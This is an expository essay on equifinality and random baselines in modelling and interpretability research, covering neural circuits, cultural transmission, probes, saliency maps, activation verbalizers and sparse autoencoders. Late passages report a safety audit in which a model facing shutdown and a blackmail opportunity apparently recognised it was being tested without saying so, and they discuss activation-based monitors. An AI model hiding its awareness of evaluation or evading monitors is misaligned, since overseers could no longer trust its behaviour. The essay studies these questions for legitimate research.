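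The 452,516 circuits varied widely. They included all 150 combinations of model neurons, and across the set, six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. Two circuits with almost the same rhythm differed at least threefold in every conductance that Prinz and colleagues plotted for them.

Stricter requirements helped only a little. Prinz and colleagues picked one fast, one medium and one slow circuit and looked for others within 10% of each on all 15 features. They found 534, 633 and 207 matches, respectively, and most synapses in each group still varied over the whole range. Recording more lobsters would measure the normal ranges more precisely but would not make them much narrower, because they are wide due to differences between lobsters.

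The exception was the synapse from LP to PY. It was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the successful circuits, and earlier experiments had found that it is weak in real animals too. The search therefore gave good evidence about the strength of this synapse but almost none about the strength of any other synapse taken singly. A researcher who had found only one successful circuit could not have told which of its seven synaptic strengths were likely to match those in real animals.

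Later work with other methods has found similar variety. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* <br>

estimates the whole range of settings that fit the rhythm of a crab's circuit, using a model with 31 parameters. That work also asks whether one could move gradually from one good setting to another without losing the rhythm. In simpler simulated circuits with the same order of burst starts and ends, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reports that 7 of 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of their allowed range.

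Prinz and colleagues suggested that real animals might also produce the same rhythm with very different circuits. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of simulated circuits is a suitable way to find out. Their doubt is reasonable, because the search shows only that such variety is possible in a simplified model. The 2.2% depends on which strengths the researchers chose to try, so it is not the probability that a lobster has a particular circuit. Prinz and colleagues also cite direct measurements, which are better evidence for real variety. These show severalfold differences between animals in the electrical properties of the same neuron.

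Researchers can distinguish circuits with the same rhythm by disturbing them. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains that injecting current into a network of rhythmic neurons can shift the timing of their bursts, and that these shifts can reveal how strong the connections are. The shifts are a new kind of data, as the readings from the extra rain gauges were.

### Copying pots and copying neighbours

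Similar problems arise in the study of cultural transmission, or how people and animals learn from one another. Under random copying, the chance of adopting a design equals its share of the designs in use. Under conformist copying, people adopt common designs more often than random copying would predict, and under anti-conformist copying they adopt rare ones more often. Archaeologists cannot watch prehistoric potters learn, so they try to infer the copying rule from how common each design was.

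*Revealing patterns of cultural transmission from frequency data* (Crema, Kandler and Shennan, 2016) re-examined early farmers' pottery from the Merzbach valley in Germany. A 2001 study of this pottery had found more variety than random copying predicts and inferred anti-conformity, while a 2003 study had found a good fit to random copying. The studies used different statistics, but both assumed that the way people copied had stayed the same long enough for the mix of common and rare designs to settle.

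To test that assumption, Crema and colleagues simulated the production of 5,804 pots with 36 designs over about 180 years. They ran each of three versions of their model ten million times with random settings, and kept the 200 runs whose design frequencies were closest to the observed ones. This resembles GLUE, except that the score is the distance between those frequencies. A parameter b set the copying rule, with zero for random copying, positive values for anti-conformity and negative values for conformity.

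With everything held constant, the best estimate of b was 0.028, with a 95% interval from −0.005 to 0.102. This suggests weak anti-conformity but does not exclude random copying. Letting the number of potters vary raised the estimate to 0.066. Neither version could reproduce the steady rise of several designs in the later phases. Anti-conformist potters might take up a rare design but would lose interest as it became common.

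The third version allowed a different copying rule in each phase. It fitted much better, and its estimates suggested that potters favoured rare designs early on and common ones later. The better fit is weaker evidence for this shift than it appears, because the third version had separate settings for each phase and started each phase from the observed frequencies of the one before, so it never predicted more than one phase ahead. Crema and colleagues also acknowledge that the estimates for single phases overlap and that some designs may simply have been more attractive. The results more strongly support the conclusion that no fixed rule of the kind they tested explains the pottery.

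Barrett (2019), in *Equifinality in empirical studies of cultural transmission*, argues that all empirical studies of social learning can have this problem, including controlled experiments. One of his examples is the S-shaped adoption curve, in which a new behaviour spreads slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Henrich (2001) had argued that biased copying consistently produces such curves and individual learning alone generally does not. But if people discover a new tool independently, and most do so at around the same time, the total number of users will also follow an S-shaped curve.

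Researchers have argued about a second S-shaped curve, which relates the chance of adopting a behaviour to how common it already is. If 60% of a group does A, a conformist adopts A with a probability above 60%. For example, someone who looks at three random members and copies the majority will adopt A with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016), in *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*, simulated groups of 100 individuals under eight rules without any conformist bias, and an S-shaped curve fitted better than a straight line for two of them:

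- Everyone copied at random from the same five demonstrators. Such a small group soon agrees by chance, after which everyone copies its behaviour, even while many others have yet to adopt it.
- Everyone preferred the same one of two behaviours. They always copied it when they saw it, but copied the other only some of the time.

Smaldino, Aplin and Farine replied in *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission* (2018) that the curve for shared preferences was an artefact. Every simulation had started with the two behaviours about equally common, and Acerbi and colleagues had pooled 1,000 runs. A rose from 50% when the group preferred it and fell when the group preferred B, so nearly all the data above 50% came from the first kind of run and nearly all the data below 50% came from the second. Suppose individuals copy the less preferred behaviour a fifth of the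 time. An individual then adopts A with probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 when A is at 40%, and with probability 0.6 when A is at 60%. Pooling the runs joins two straight lines in the middle, which produces the apparent S. The S disappeared when Smaldino and colleagues varied the starting frequencies, which is more realistic because a new behaviour usually starts with a single innovator.

Smaldino and colleagues are right about the preference rule, and their criticism applies to any claim of equifinality. A simulation is a serious rival only if it reproduces the pattern when researchers collect and analyse its data in the same way as the real data. Smaldino and colleagues also recommend that researchers continue to treat the S-shaped curve as evidence of conformity, because they consider the remaining exceptions unrealistic or very specific. This seems too confident for animals that learn mostly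 from a few active individuals. Acerbi and colleagues suggest checking for such individuals, and testing a control group without demonstrators to see whether the animals already prefer one behaviour.

### Asking what the model could not have fitted

In *How Persuasive Is a Good Fit?* (2000), the psychologists Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler argued that a good fit means little until we know which results the model could not have fitted, how precisely the data rule out other results, and whether any of the results the model forbids were likely.

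In the lobster example, burst order is useful for choosing between settings of the model, but it is weak evidence that the model as a whole is right. Only 20% of the simulated circuits produced bursts in the right order, so the order rules out most of the settings tested. But other circuits in the same database produced the reverse order, with PY before LP, so if real lobsters had the reverse order, researchers could have matched that too.

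Before collecting data, a researcher can check how narrow a model's predictions are by running it with many random settings and recording the range of results. If the results cover almost every plausible outcome, it is better to find a measurement on which the model makes a narrower prediction.

### Several patterns at once

In the 1990s the ecologist Volker Grimm and his colleagues began developing pattern-oriented modelling, which tests a simulation against several patterns from the real system. Each pattern may be easy to reproduce alone, but few mechanisms will reproduce them all.

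The model must match all the patterns with the same settings. Suppose a river model reproduces the winter floods only if its soil drains slowly, and the low summer flows only if its soil drains quickly. Recalibrating it for each season would give two good fits, but no single version would fit both seasons. *Linking Pattern With Process in (Meta)community ecology*, by Leibold, Barbier and colleagues, describes a case from the forest on Barro Colorado Island. In 2015 Felix May and colleagues found that a neutral model could match several patterns there one at a time but failed when tested on them together, because no consistent parameter values matched them all.

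Matching more patterns does not always provide more evidence for a mechanism. A hydrologist can score a model against the same flow record by its average error, its error at the peaks and its error on a logarithmic scale, but Beven expects to learn more from a different kind of observation, such as the chemistry of the water. Leibold and colleagues also caution that testing several patterns makes some mechanisms more plausible but does not establish which one is operating.

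Whether equifinality matters depends on the purpose. Leibold and colleagues point out that a model can forecast well without explaining the cause, and Barrett suggests that equifinality need not be a problem if the aim is to predict cultural change. Relying on such forecasts is safest while conditions stay the same. Two models that fit past data equally well may predict different outcomes if the climate changes or someone removes a synapse, and those differences are a good guide to which experiment to do next.

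### Model recovery

Researchers often fit several simulations and choose the one that fits best. Model recovery tests whether this procedure would find the right answer if they already knew it. Hydrologists have done something similar since at least 1971, by generating flows from a model with known parameters, adding errors, and checking whether calibration recovers the parameters. To compare mechanisms, the steps are:

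1. Use each candidate to generate many artificial data sets, with realistic settings and with the same size and noise as the real data.
2. Fit every candidate to every data set, using exactly the procedure planned for the real data.
3. Count how often each candidate fits best, separately for each true mechanism.

Suppose there are two candidates, A and B, and 100 data sets from each:

| Data made by | A fits best | B fits best |
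|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 |
| B | 60 | 40 |

A finding that A fits best is weaker evidence for A than one would conclude from the first row alone. A fits best in 90% of the data sets generated from A, but also in 60% of those generated from B, perhaps because A is more flexible. If the two were equally plausible beforehand and A fits the real data best, the probability of A rises only from 50% to 90/(90 + 60) = 60%. A finding that B fits best would be more informative, raising the probability of B to 40/(40 + 10) = 80%.

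Now suppose the data also show a second pattern, which appears in 80% of data sets made by A and 10% of those made by B. If the two results are independent under each mechanism, the ratios multiply. The odds in favour of A become 1.5 × 8 = 12 to 1, a probability of about 92%. The second pattern supports A much more strongly than the first because B rarely produces it.

The results may not be independent, however. In the least favourable case, all ten of B's data sets with the second pattern are also among the 60 that A fits best, and only 70 of A's data sets pass both tests. The probability of A is then 70/(70 + 10) = 87.5%. The researcher can count how many artificial data sets pass both tests instead of guessing.

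Model recovery covers only the mechanisms that someone thought to include. Suppose A also fits best in 95 of 100 data sets made by a third mechanism, C. If all three were equally plausible beforehand, a win for A gives it a probability of only 90/(90 + 60 + 95) = 37%. Beven makes a similar point in hydrology, where a procedure that recovers the right parameters from artificial data when the model is correct may not do so for a real river, which no model describes exactly. Researchers should therefore generate some data from mechanisms outside the list. They should also check whether the winner fits well enough to accept, because comparing fits always produces a winner, even if every candidate is wrong.

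## Random networks as a baseline for saliency maps, probes and descriptions of activations

A neural network is much easier to randomise than an archipelago. A researcher can replace some or all of its weights with random numbers, run the same analysis again, and repeat this as often as the computing budget allows. Four baselines are common in research on what activations contain:

| Baseline | What it removes | What it tests |
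|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The link between the data and the property of interest | Can the probe memorise? |
| All weights randomised | Everything the network learned | Did training contribute anything? |
| Trained embeddings with random later layers | What the later layers learned | Did those layers add anything? |
| A reader given only the input text | The activations | Were the activations needed? |

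An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word or piece of a word in a language model's input. Training sets these numbers along with the other weights. The reader in the last row is a second language model that describes the first model's activations in words.

The right baseline depends on the claim. Suppose a probe that predicts a sentence's tense from a network's fifth layer does far better than a probe trained on shuffled labels, but no better than a probe trained on a random network. The activations then contain information about tense, but these results give no evidence that training put it there.

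### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours each pixel of a picture according to how much it affected a network's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as a pixel gets brighter. If the network were a single unit with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, the gradient for pixel i would be its weight, wᵢ. Another kind multiplies the gradient by the brightness, which in this example gives wᵢxᵢ.

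In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They randomised trained image classifiers one layer at a time, starting from the output, and checked how much the maps changed. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which forces a network to memorise its training pictures, and compared the maps with those of normally trained networks. Plain gradients changed as they should. Guided backpropagation, popular for its sharp pictures, gave nearly the same maps after the higher layers had become random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks outlines without any learning.

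A map of wᵢxᵢ can look convincing even when the network has learned nothing. In a picture of a white 7 on a black background, the background pixels have zero brightness, so wᵢxᵢ is zero there whatever the weights are. The map will have the shape of a 7 even if the weights are random, and a viewer might conclude that the network had learned to look at the digit.

Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld objected in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that the choice of task could explain some of these results. In the example of the 7, only the white strokes can affect the output of a trained or a random network, so even a perfect method would give the two networks somewhat similar maps. They experimented on simple tasks of their own and found that some of the earlier conclusions may have come from the tasks rather than the methods. One way to avoid the problem is to use pictures in which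 the most conspicuous object is irrelevant and the answer depends on something else, such as a small mark in a corner. A map that highlights the object is then clearly wrong.

Alexander Binder and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised two further problems. A map of pure noise does very well on the test because it looks different each time. And when only a network's top layers are randomised, the trained layers underneath still influence the output. Suppose two channels with activations of 10 and 1 feed into the randomised part. If their new weights are drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero, the stronger channel will still contribute more to the output about 94% of the time. A correct map should therefore keep some resemblance to the original, but a test that gives the highest scores to the largest changes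 will score it lower for doing so. Binder and colleagues found that the test ranked methods differently from measures of whether the highlighted pixels really affect the output.

Anna Hedström and colleagues proposed two fixes in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023). One averages maps over slightly altered copies of the picture to reduce noise. The other randomises the whole network and checks whether the map becomes more complex, instead of measuring how similar the two maps look. The second fix assumes that a trained network should produce simpler maps than a random one, which is plausible for pictures of objects but may not hold for every task.

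The original randomisation test is now more useful for rejecting methods than for ranking them. If randomising the whole network leaves a saliency map unchanged on a task where it should change, the map cannot be showing what the network learned. But a map that passes the test may still be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites later work in which researchers altered a picture so that the network's output stayed the same but the saliency map changed arbitrarily. Such a map could easily pass the test.

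### Control tasks for probes

A probe has its own weights, so it can learn things that the network did not. Ordinary label shuffling is a poor way to detect this. For example, shuffling the part-of-speech labels of all the words in a text makes the test labels unrelated to the training labels, so even a probe that memorises its training data perfectly will score no better than chance on the test.

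John Hewitt and Percy Liang found a way round this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In their control task for parts of speech, each word receives a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. "Cat" might always count as an adverb and "ran" as a preposition. These labels carry over to new sentences, but no network could have learned them beforehand, so a probe can score well only by memorising a label for each word. Hewitt and Liang define

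selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Suppose a simple probe scores 95% on real parts of speech and 65% on the control, while a more flexible one scores 96% and 90%. Their selectivities are 30 and 6 points. The flexible probe is slightly more accurate, but its accuracy is much weaker evidence about the network because the probe does nearly as well on meaningless labels.

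Hewitt and Liang applied this to ELMo, a 2018 language model, and found that popular probes were not selective. Restricting flexible probes could make them more selective, but dropout, a common method that switches off random units during training, did not help. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate on parts of speech than probes on the second, but those on the second were much more selective, so it was unclear which layer represented parts of speech better.

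Selectivity alone cannot settle that question. The control task measures how easily a probe can recognise individual words. When a layer mixes each word with its neighbours, individual words become harder to recognise, so selectivity rises even if the layer represents parts of speech no better. Selectivity is most useful for choosing between probes on the same layer, because the activations are the same for each probe.

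In a trained network, the embeddings of nouns tend to be closer to one another than to those of verbs, so a probe can learn a rule that covers many nouns. Random embeddings lack this arrangement, so a probe must learn each word's part of speech separately, just as it must learn each random label in the control task, and its selectivity should be close to zero. A probe can therefore reach high accuracy on a random network by memorising words.

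Tiago Pimentel and colleagues (2020) argued for the opposite approach in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. If the aim is to measure how much information the activations contain, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however flexible, since a weak probe will underestimate it. But a network calculates its activations from the sentence alone, so they cannot contain more information about a word's part of speech than the sentence does. In symbols, with T for the part of speech, R for the activations and S for the sentence,

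I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S),

where I is the mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The limit is the same for trained and random networks. If a random network gives every sentence different activations, it keeps all the information, and a sufficiently powerful probe could recover it.

This is a good reason to ask how easily a property can be extracted from a layer rather than whether the layer contains it. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures this by counting the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, a probe predicts a batch of labels, sees the correct ones, trains on them and moves on to the next batch. If the probe gave the correct label probability p, that label takes log₂(1/p) bits to send, which is 1 bit at 50% and about 0.15 bits at 90%.

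Suppose a probe must predict 1,000 labels of two equally common kinds, so each guess takes 1 bit. With a trained network, the probe guesses the first 100 labels and then needs 0.3 bits for each of the other 900, a total of 100 + 270 = 370 bits. With a random network, it guesses the first 500 and then needs 0.3 bits for each of the other 500, a total of 500 + 150 = 650 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the property was much easier to learn from the trained network.

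Control tasks are still a useful check on a probe's flexibility, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes shuffled labels and similar controls among its recommended baselines. But these controls do not replace random networks, because a selective probe can succeed due to regularities already present in the words. Finding out what training contributed requires a comparison with an untrained network.

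### One hundred random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares trained networks with random ones on three probing tasks. The first version, from December 2025, used 20 random networks for each task, and the revision of November 2026 used 100:

| Task | Trained network | What is random in the baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | All weights | No layer distinguishable from random networks |
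| Parts of speech | BERT | All weights | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Coordinates of places | Pythia-160m | All weights except the embeddings | Final layers significantly better |

For sentiment, the researchers averaged the activations over the words of each text and trained a linear probe, which uses only a weighted sum of the activations, to tell positive texts from negative ones. They used ten-fold cross-validation on 1,000 texts, training on 900 and testing on the other 100, ten times, so that each text was tested once. The probe did much better than guessing on every layer of BERT, but its results on each layer were statistically indistinguishable from those on the random networks.

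Random networks do well here because a random embedding still identifies its word. "Dreadful" has the same list of numbers every time, so the activations differ depending on whether the text contains it, even after averaging. A probe can learn from the labels that this difference goes with negative reviews, even if the embedding and the layers above it have learned nothing about sentiment.

The first version of the experiment used 20 random networks, too few to reliably detect a layer that was only moderately better than them. Suppose one layer of the trained network is better than 98% of all possible random networks. To be significant at the 5% level, it has to beat all 20, which happens with probability 0.98²⁰, or 67%, so the test will miss it about a third of the time. With 100 random networks, up to four can match or beat the layer, and it will pass 95% of the time.

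BERT remained indistinguishable from the random networks on sentiment with 100 copies, so the small number of copies in the first version was probably not the main reason. If the threshold was 5% without a correction for multiple tests, at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as BERT at every layer. But adding copies only describes the random networks more precisely, and does not make each probe's accuracy less noisy. BERT has 768 activations per word at each layer, so the probe had to set 768 weights from just 900 texts and could easily overfit. The effect size relative to random networks also rose clearly in the later layers, as expected if training had a real effect that the test was too weak to detect. The result is good evidence that beating random guesses was a misleading standard, but it gives little reason to think that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. A test would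 be more informative if it used many more texts and set in advance how large a difference counts as negligible.

For parts of speech, the probes used the activations of individual words in 500 sentences. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, as earlier studies had found, and only those layers significantly outperformed the random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against concluding that the other layers lack information about parts of speech. Much of that information is already in the words themselves and remains after they pass through random layers, so the relevant quantity is how much the trained network adds.

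An average over all words can make this addition look small. "The" is always a determiner, and a probe can memorise that from random activations. Suppose 85% of words are this easy and both networks get them all right, while the rest need context, such as "record", which can be a noun or a verb. If the trained network gets 80% of the difficult words right and the random one gets 40%, their overall accuracies are 97% and 91%. The gap is 6 points overall but 40 points on the difficult words. Unrelated species diluted the early tests of island birds in the same way. As in that case, the remedy is to test the relevant cases separately, so a researcher who claims that BERT uses context to identify parts of speech should test ambiguous words on their own.

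The significance of the middle layers also depends on how one counts the tests, since 100 random networks are too few for a Bonferroni correction over 12 layers. Agreement with earlier studies is better support than the several neighbouring layers that stood out, because each layer builds on the one before and their results are not independent.

### What the later layers add

The experiment on places used Pythia-160m, a language model with about 160 million weights, and place names from a 2024 study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark. They had found that linear probes could read the latitude and longitude of places from language models, and took this as evidence that the models represent space. The baseline kept the trained embeddings but randomised the blocks, which are the layers that process them.

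The score was R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe explains. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average location. The embeddings alone reached about 0.45, some 100 standard deviations above random guessing. Names contain clues about location, which makes this result less surprising. For example, places ending in "-ville" or beginning with "San" are more common in some regions than others. The embeddings could also reflect which words each piece of a name usually appeared with during training.

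After the embeddings had passed through all the random blocks, R² fell to about 0.38. It stayed above zero because each block in a language model adds its output to its input instead of replacing it, so the original embedding remains in the sum along with the noise from the random blocks.

The trained blocks did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concludes that the model learns to encode spatial information beyond what is in its embeddings. That is plausible, but the comparison with random blocks cannot establish it, because random blocks damage the information they receive. A trained network that only preserved its embeddings would score 0.45, compared with 0.38 for the random baseline. If the random networks' scores had a standard deviation of 0.003, that difference would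 be about 23 standard deviations.

The claim also requires comparing the final layers with the embeddings. A score above 0.38 shows that the trained blocks handle spatial information better than random ones, and a score clearly above 0.45 would show that they made location easier to read than it was in the embeddings. Even then, part of the improvement could come from combining the pieces of a name, because "San" and "Francisco" together identify a city better than the average of their separate embeddings does. The network learned to combine them, but a probe on the averaged embeddings cannot test whether this reflects a map of the world or memorized names.

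*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests several other baselines, some of which need no retraining and very little computing. Each suits a different claim:

- Randomising a single block tests whether that block matters to the result.
- Partly trained copies of the network show when in training a property became easy to read.
- A random rotation of the activations keeps all the distances between them but mixes the individual units.

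Rotating the activations is useless for testing a linear probe, because the probe can adjust its weights to cancel the rotation and be exactly as accurate as before. A rotation is a good baseline for the claim that one particular unit represents France, because it spreads that unit's signal over many others. If single units in the rotated activations respond to France just as well, the original unit was not special.

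### Information that the network does not use

If a probe reads tense much better from a trained network than from random ones, and the result holds against every baseline, then training has made tense easier to read. This does not show that the network uses tense to produce its output.

Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues tested this directly in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2021). They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, a task called natural language inference, using data in which a property such as tense could not help with the answer. Probes could still predict the property from the networks' activations. Much of the information came from word embeddings that had been trained earlier on other text. In artificial tasks, the researchers added properties to the data as random noise and found that networks encoded even these well above chance.

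A very small network shows how this can happen. Let its output be

y = 1 × a + 0 × b,

where activation a tracks whether the second sentence contradicts the first, and b tracks tense. A probe can read tense perfectly from b, and if b is the result of training, it may fail completely on a random network. But y does not depend on b at all, so nobody could change the answer by changing b.

In a trained network, b might be left over from earlier training in which it was useful. Tense might also be easy to read because it correlates with something the network does use, such as the presence of "yesterday". A random network with the same architecture lacks both the useful and the useless products of training, so the comparison cannot separate them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this as a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made about it, which better statistics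 cannot fix.

To show that a network uses the information a probe finds, a researcher has to change the activations and watch the output. Amnesic probing, for example, removes the information the probe relies on and checks whether the network's behaviour changes. Such interventions need their own random baselines, because removing any part of the activations may impair the network's performance.

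### Turning activations into text

A probe can look only for properties chosen in advance, so several newer tools use a second language model, the reader, to describe activations in ordinary words. The researcher runs a target model on some text, copies its activations into the reader, and asks the reader a question such as "What is the user's occupation?"

The reader may answer correctly without learning anything about the target model except what text that model was given. Activations contain a great deal of information about the input, and the reader can combine this with its own knowledge. If the input mentions the Eiffel Tower and the reader answers "Paris", it may have recovered only the tower's name from the activations and supplied the city from its own knowledge.

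*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tests this by giving the reader the original text and the question, without any activations. The reader should do worse if a task requires privileged information, which is information about the target model that isn't available from its input. It did not do worse on some tasks from earlier evaluations, so success on those tasks was not evidence that the tools reveal how the target works. In controlled experiments, the descriptions often reflected information stored in the reader rather than in the target.

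This second problem is hard to detect when the reader is a copy of the target, as it often is, because the two have the same knowledge. A reader built from an unrelated model makes it easier to tell which model's knowledge an answer reflects. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* also tried training readers on the activations of a different model, but found that this needs more work.

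How informative a correct description is depends on whether someone could have written it from the text alone:

| The description correctly states | Could a reader of the text alone have said it? |
|---|---|
| The topic of the text | Yes |
| The user's occupation, which the text implies | Usually |
| A made-up fact that only the target learned in training | Only by luck |
| Which of two answers the target is about to give, when similar models differ | Not reliably |

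*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Anthropic that trains two copies of the target model together. One turns an activation into a description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation. The descriptions became more informative as training went on, although nothing in the training explicitly rewards them for being easy to understand or faithful to the model's reasoning.

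Good reconstruction does not show that the tool's descriptions do more than summarize the input text. Activations depend on the input, so an accurate summary of it should help to reconstruct them. A suitable baseline would be to train the second copy to reconstruct activations from descriptions written by a reader who saw only the text. If these gave equally accurate reconstructions, the tool's own descriptions could be little more than summaries. The copy would need to be trained afresh on the reader's descriptions, since one trained on the tool's descriptions might do badly with others just because their style is unfamiliar.

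Fraser-Taliente and colleagues count a user's gender or occupation, when it can be inferred from context, among the informative traits. By the table above, that is weak evidence of privileged information. A more important case comes from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the tool indicated that the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a scenario where the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is having an affair and plans to shut it down. The model refused to blackmail Kyle and never mentioned a test, but descriptions of its activations included the phrase "safety evaluation context". Across 16 evaluations, the tool's measure of test recognition exceeded 5% in ten, while the model's stated recognition was near zero in most.

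A person or a copy of Claude that had read only the story about Kyle might also call it contrived. The tool could therefore have reconstructed the story from the activations and judged it contrived itself, so the description may not reflect a belief that affected what the model did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies by independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompt. These checks are better evidence than the wording of the descriptions.

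Another way to deal with the problem is to keep the input fixed and change the model. Suppose a researcher runs the story about Kyle through versions of a model from before and after some stage of training, and uses the same reader to describe the activations of both. A reader that relied only on the text would give the same answer for both, apart from chance variation. If the reader reports suspicion much more often for one version, the difference must come from the activations. It could still reflect a general change in how the model represents text, so the researcher should also check that descriptions of ordinary conversations have not changed in the same way.

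Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the tool on a benchmark where automated agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool did better than the baselines, and could succeed without the misaligned model's training data. This is stronger evidence for privileged information than the descriptions of users, because the fault lies in the model's weights and someone reading ordinary input text would have no reason to suspect it. The model's behaviour may also reveal the fault, so the fairest comparison is with agents that can question the model just as much but cannot see descriptions of its activations.

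Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from the goal of fully explaining networks and towards safety work that can have an effect within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations.

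The input text alone is too weak a baseline for a monitor, because a safety team can also read the model's reasoning and see what it does. A monitor that reads all of this should be compared with one that also reads the activations. Suppose a text monitor catches 60 of 100 harmful actions and an activation monitor catches 55, including 20 that the text monitor missed. Together they catch 80, so the activations are useful even though the activation monitor is worse on its own. But a second text monitor might have caught some of the same 20, and any extra monitor can raise more false alarms. The team should therefore compare the pair with two text monitors, with both pairs set to raise the same number of false alarms.

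## Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is trained to split a network's activations into simpler parts, which researchers then try to interpret. Two groups have used random baselines to test whether those parts reflect anything learned. One trained SAEs on random networks, and the other made part of the SAE random.

### How an SAE works

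A layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, produces 2,304 activations at each token (a word or piece of a word). According to the superposition hypothesis, the layer can represent far more than 2,304 concepts, because each concept has its own direction (a particular mix of activations) and only a few concepts are active at once.

An SAE tries to recover these directions. Its encoder turns the list of activations, x, into a much longer list of numbers called latents, most of which are zero. Its decoder has one direction d for each latent and adds up those of the active ones:

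x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

Here the z's are the latents and b is a constant. Training tries to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ),

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty for using latents. Suppose b is zero, the activations are (3, 4), and the decoder's directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the activations exactly with 3 of the first direction and 4 of the second, at a penalty of 7λ, or with 5 of the third, at a penalty of 5λ. Training favours the cheaper solution, whether or not the network treats (0.6, 0.8) as a unit.

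Newer sparse autoencoders limit the number of active latents in other ways. TopK keeps a fixed number for each token, BatchTopK keeps a fixed average per token across a batch, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.

Nobody knows the true directions in a language model, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect scores. Four are common:

- **Explained variance** is 1 minus the SAE's squared error divided by the error from always guessing the average activations. Perfect reconstruction scores 1.
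- **Automated explanation** uses one language model to describe a latent from passages that activate it strongly. Another model then uses the description to predict which other passages activate it. Guessing scores 0.5.
- **Sparse probing** picks the latent that best separates, say, positive from negative reviews, and trains a probe on that latent alone. Guessing again scores 0.5.
- **Causal editing** replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. The score averages success at changing the target fact and at leaving the others alone.

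### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They compared each trained model with three random versions and a control:

- the model before any training
- a model with new random weights that keep the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
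- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place
- a noise control, in which the trained model receives a new random embedding every time a token occurs, so that even the same word never looks the same twice

The experiment used 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE, and Llama 3.1 70B wrote and tested their descriptions. In the largest model, the explanation scores for the trained and random versions nearly overlapped at every tested layer, while the noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one.

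A sample of 100 latents from each SAE could miss a small difference. If individual latents' scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, the difference between two SAEs' average scores has a standard error of about 0.02, so a gap of 0.04 could be due to chance. But the control shows that the test can detect a large difference, and the pattern held at many layers. The near-overlap is therefore good evidence that a high average score does not require a trained network.

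Random networks score well partly because each token has a consistent embedding, as with probes. Heap and colleagues add that random weights can preserve the sparse structure an SAE looks for. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a long list of mostly inactive concepts and D holds their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

The same few concepts are active and only their directions have changed, so an SAE may find them just as easily. In experiments with small random networks, the outputs sometimes looked sparser than the inputs. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving or creating sparsity matters more in language models.

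### Token entropy

The random networks' latents tended to be simpler. In the 6.9-billion-weight model before training, a latent in layer 12 was active on the token "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. In the trained model, a latent in layer 8 was active on "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development. A description can be accurate for either kind of latent, so the explanation score barely distinguishes them.

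Heap and colleagues measured the difference with token entropy. If π(v) is the share of a latent's activity that falls on token v, its entropy is

H = −Σ π(v) ln π(v).

A latent that is active only on the token "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or 2.08. The average entropy rose from layer to layer in trained networks, but in random networks it was generally lower and did not rise.

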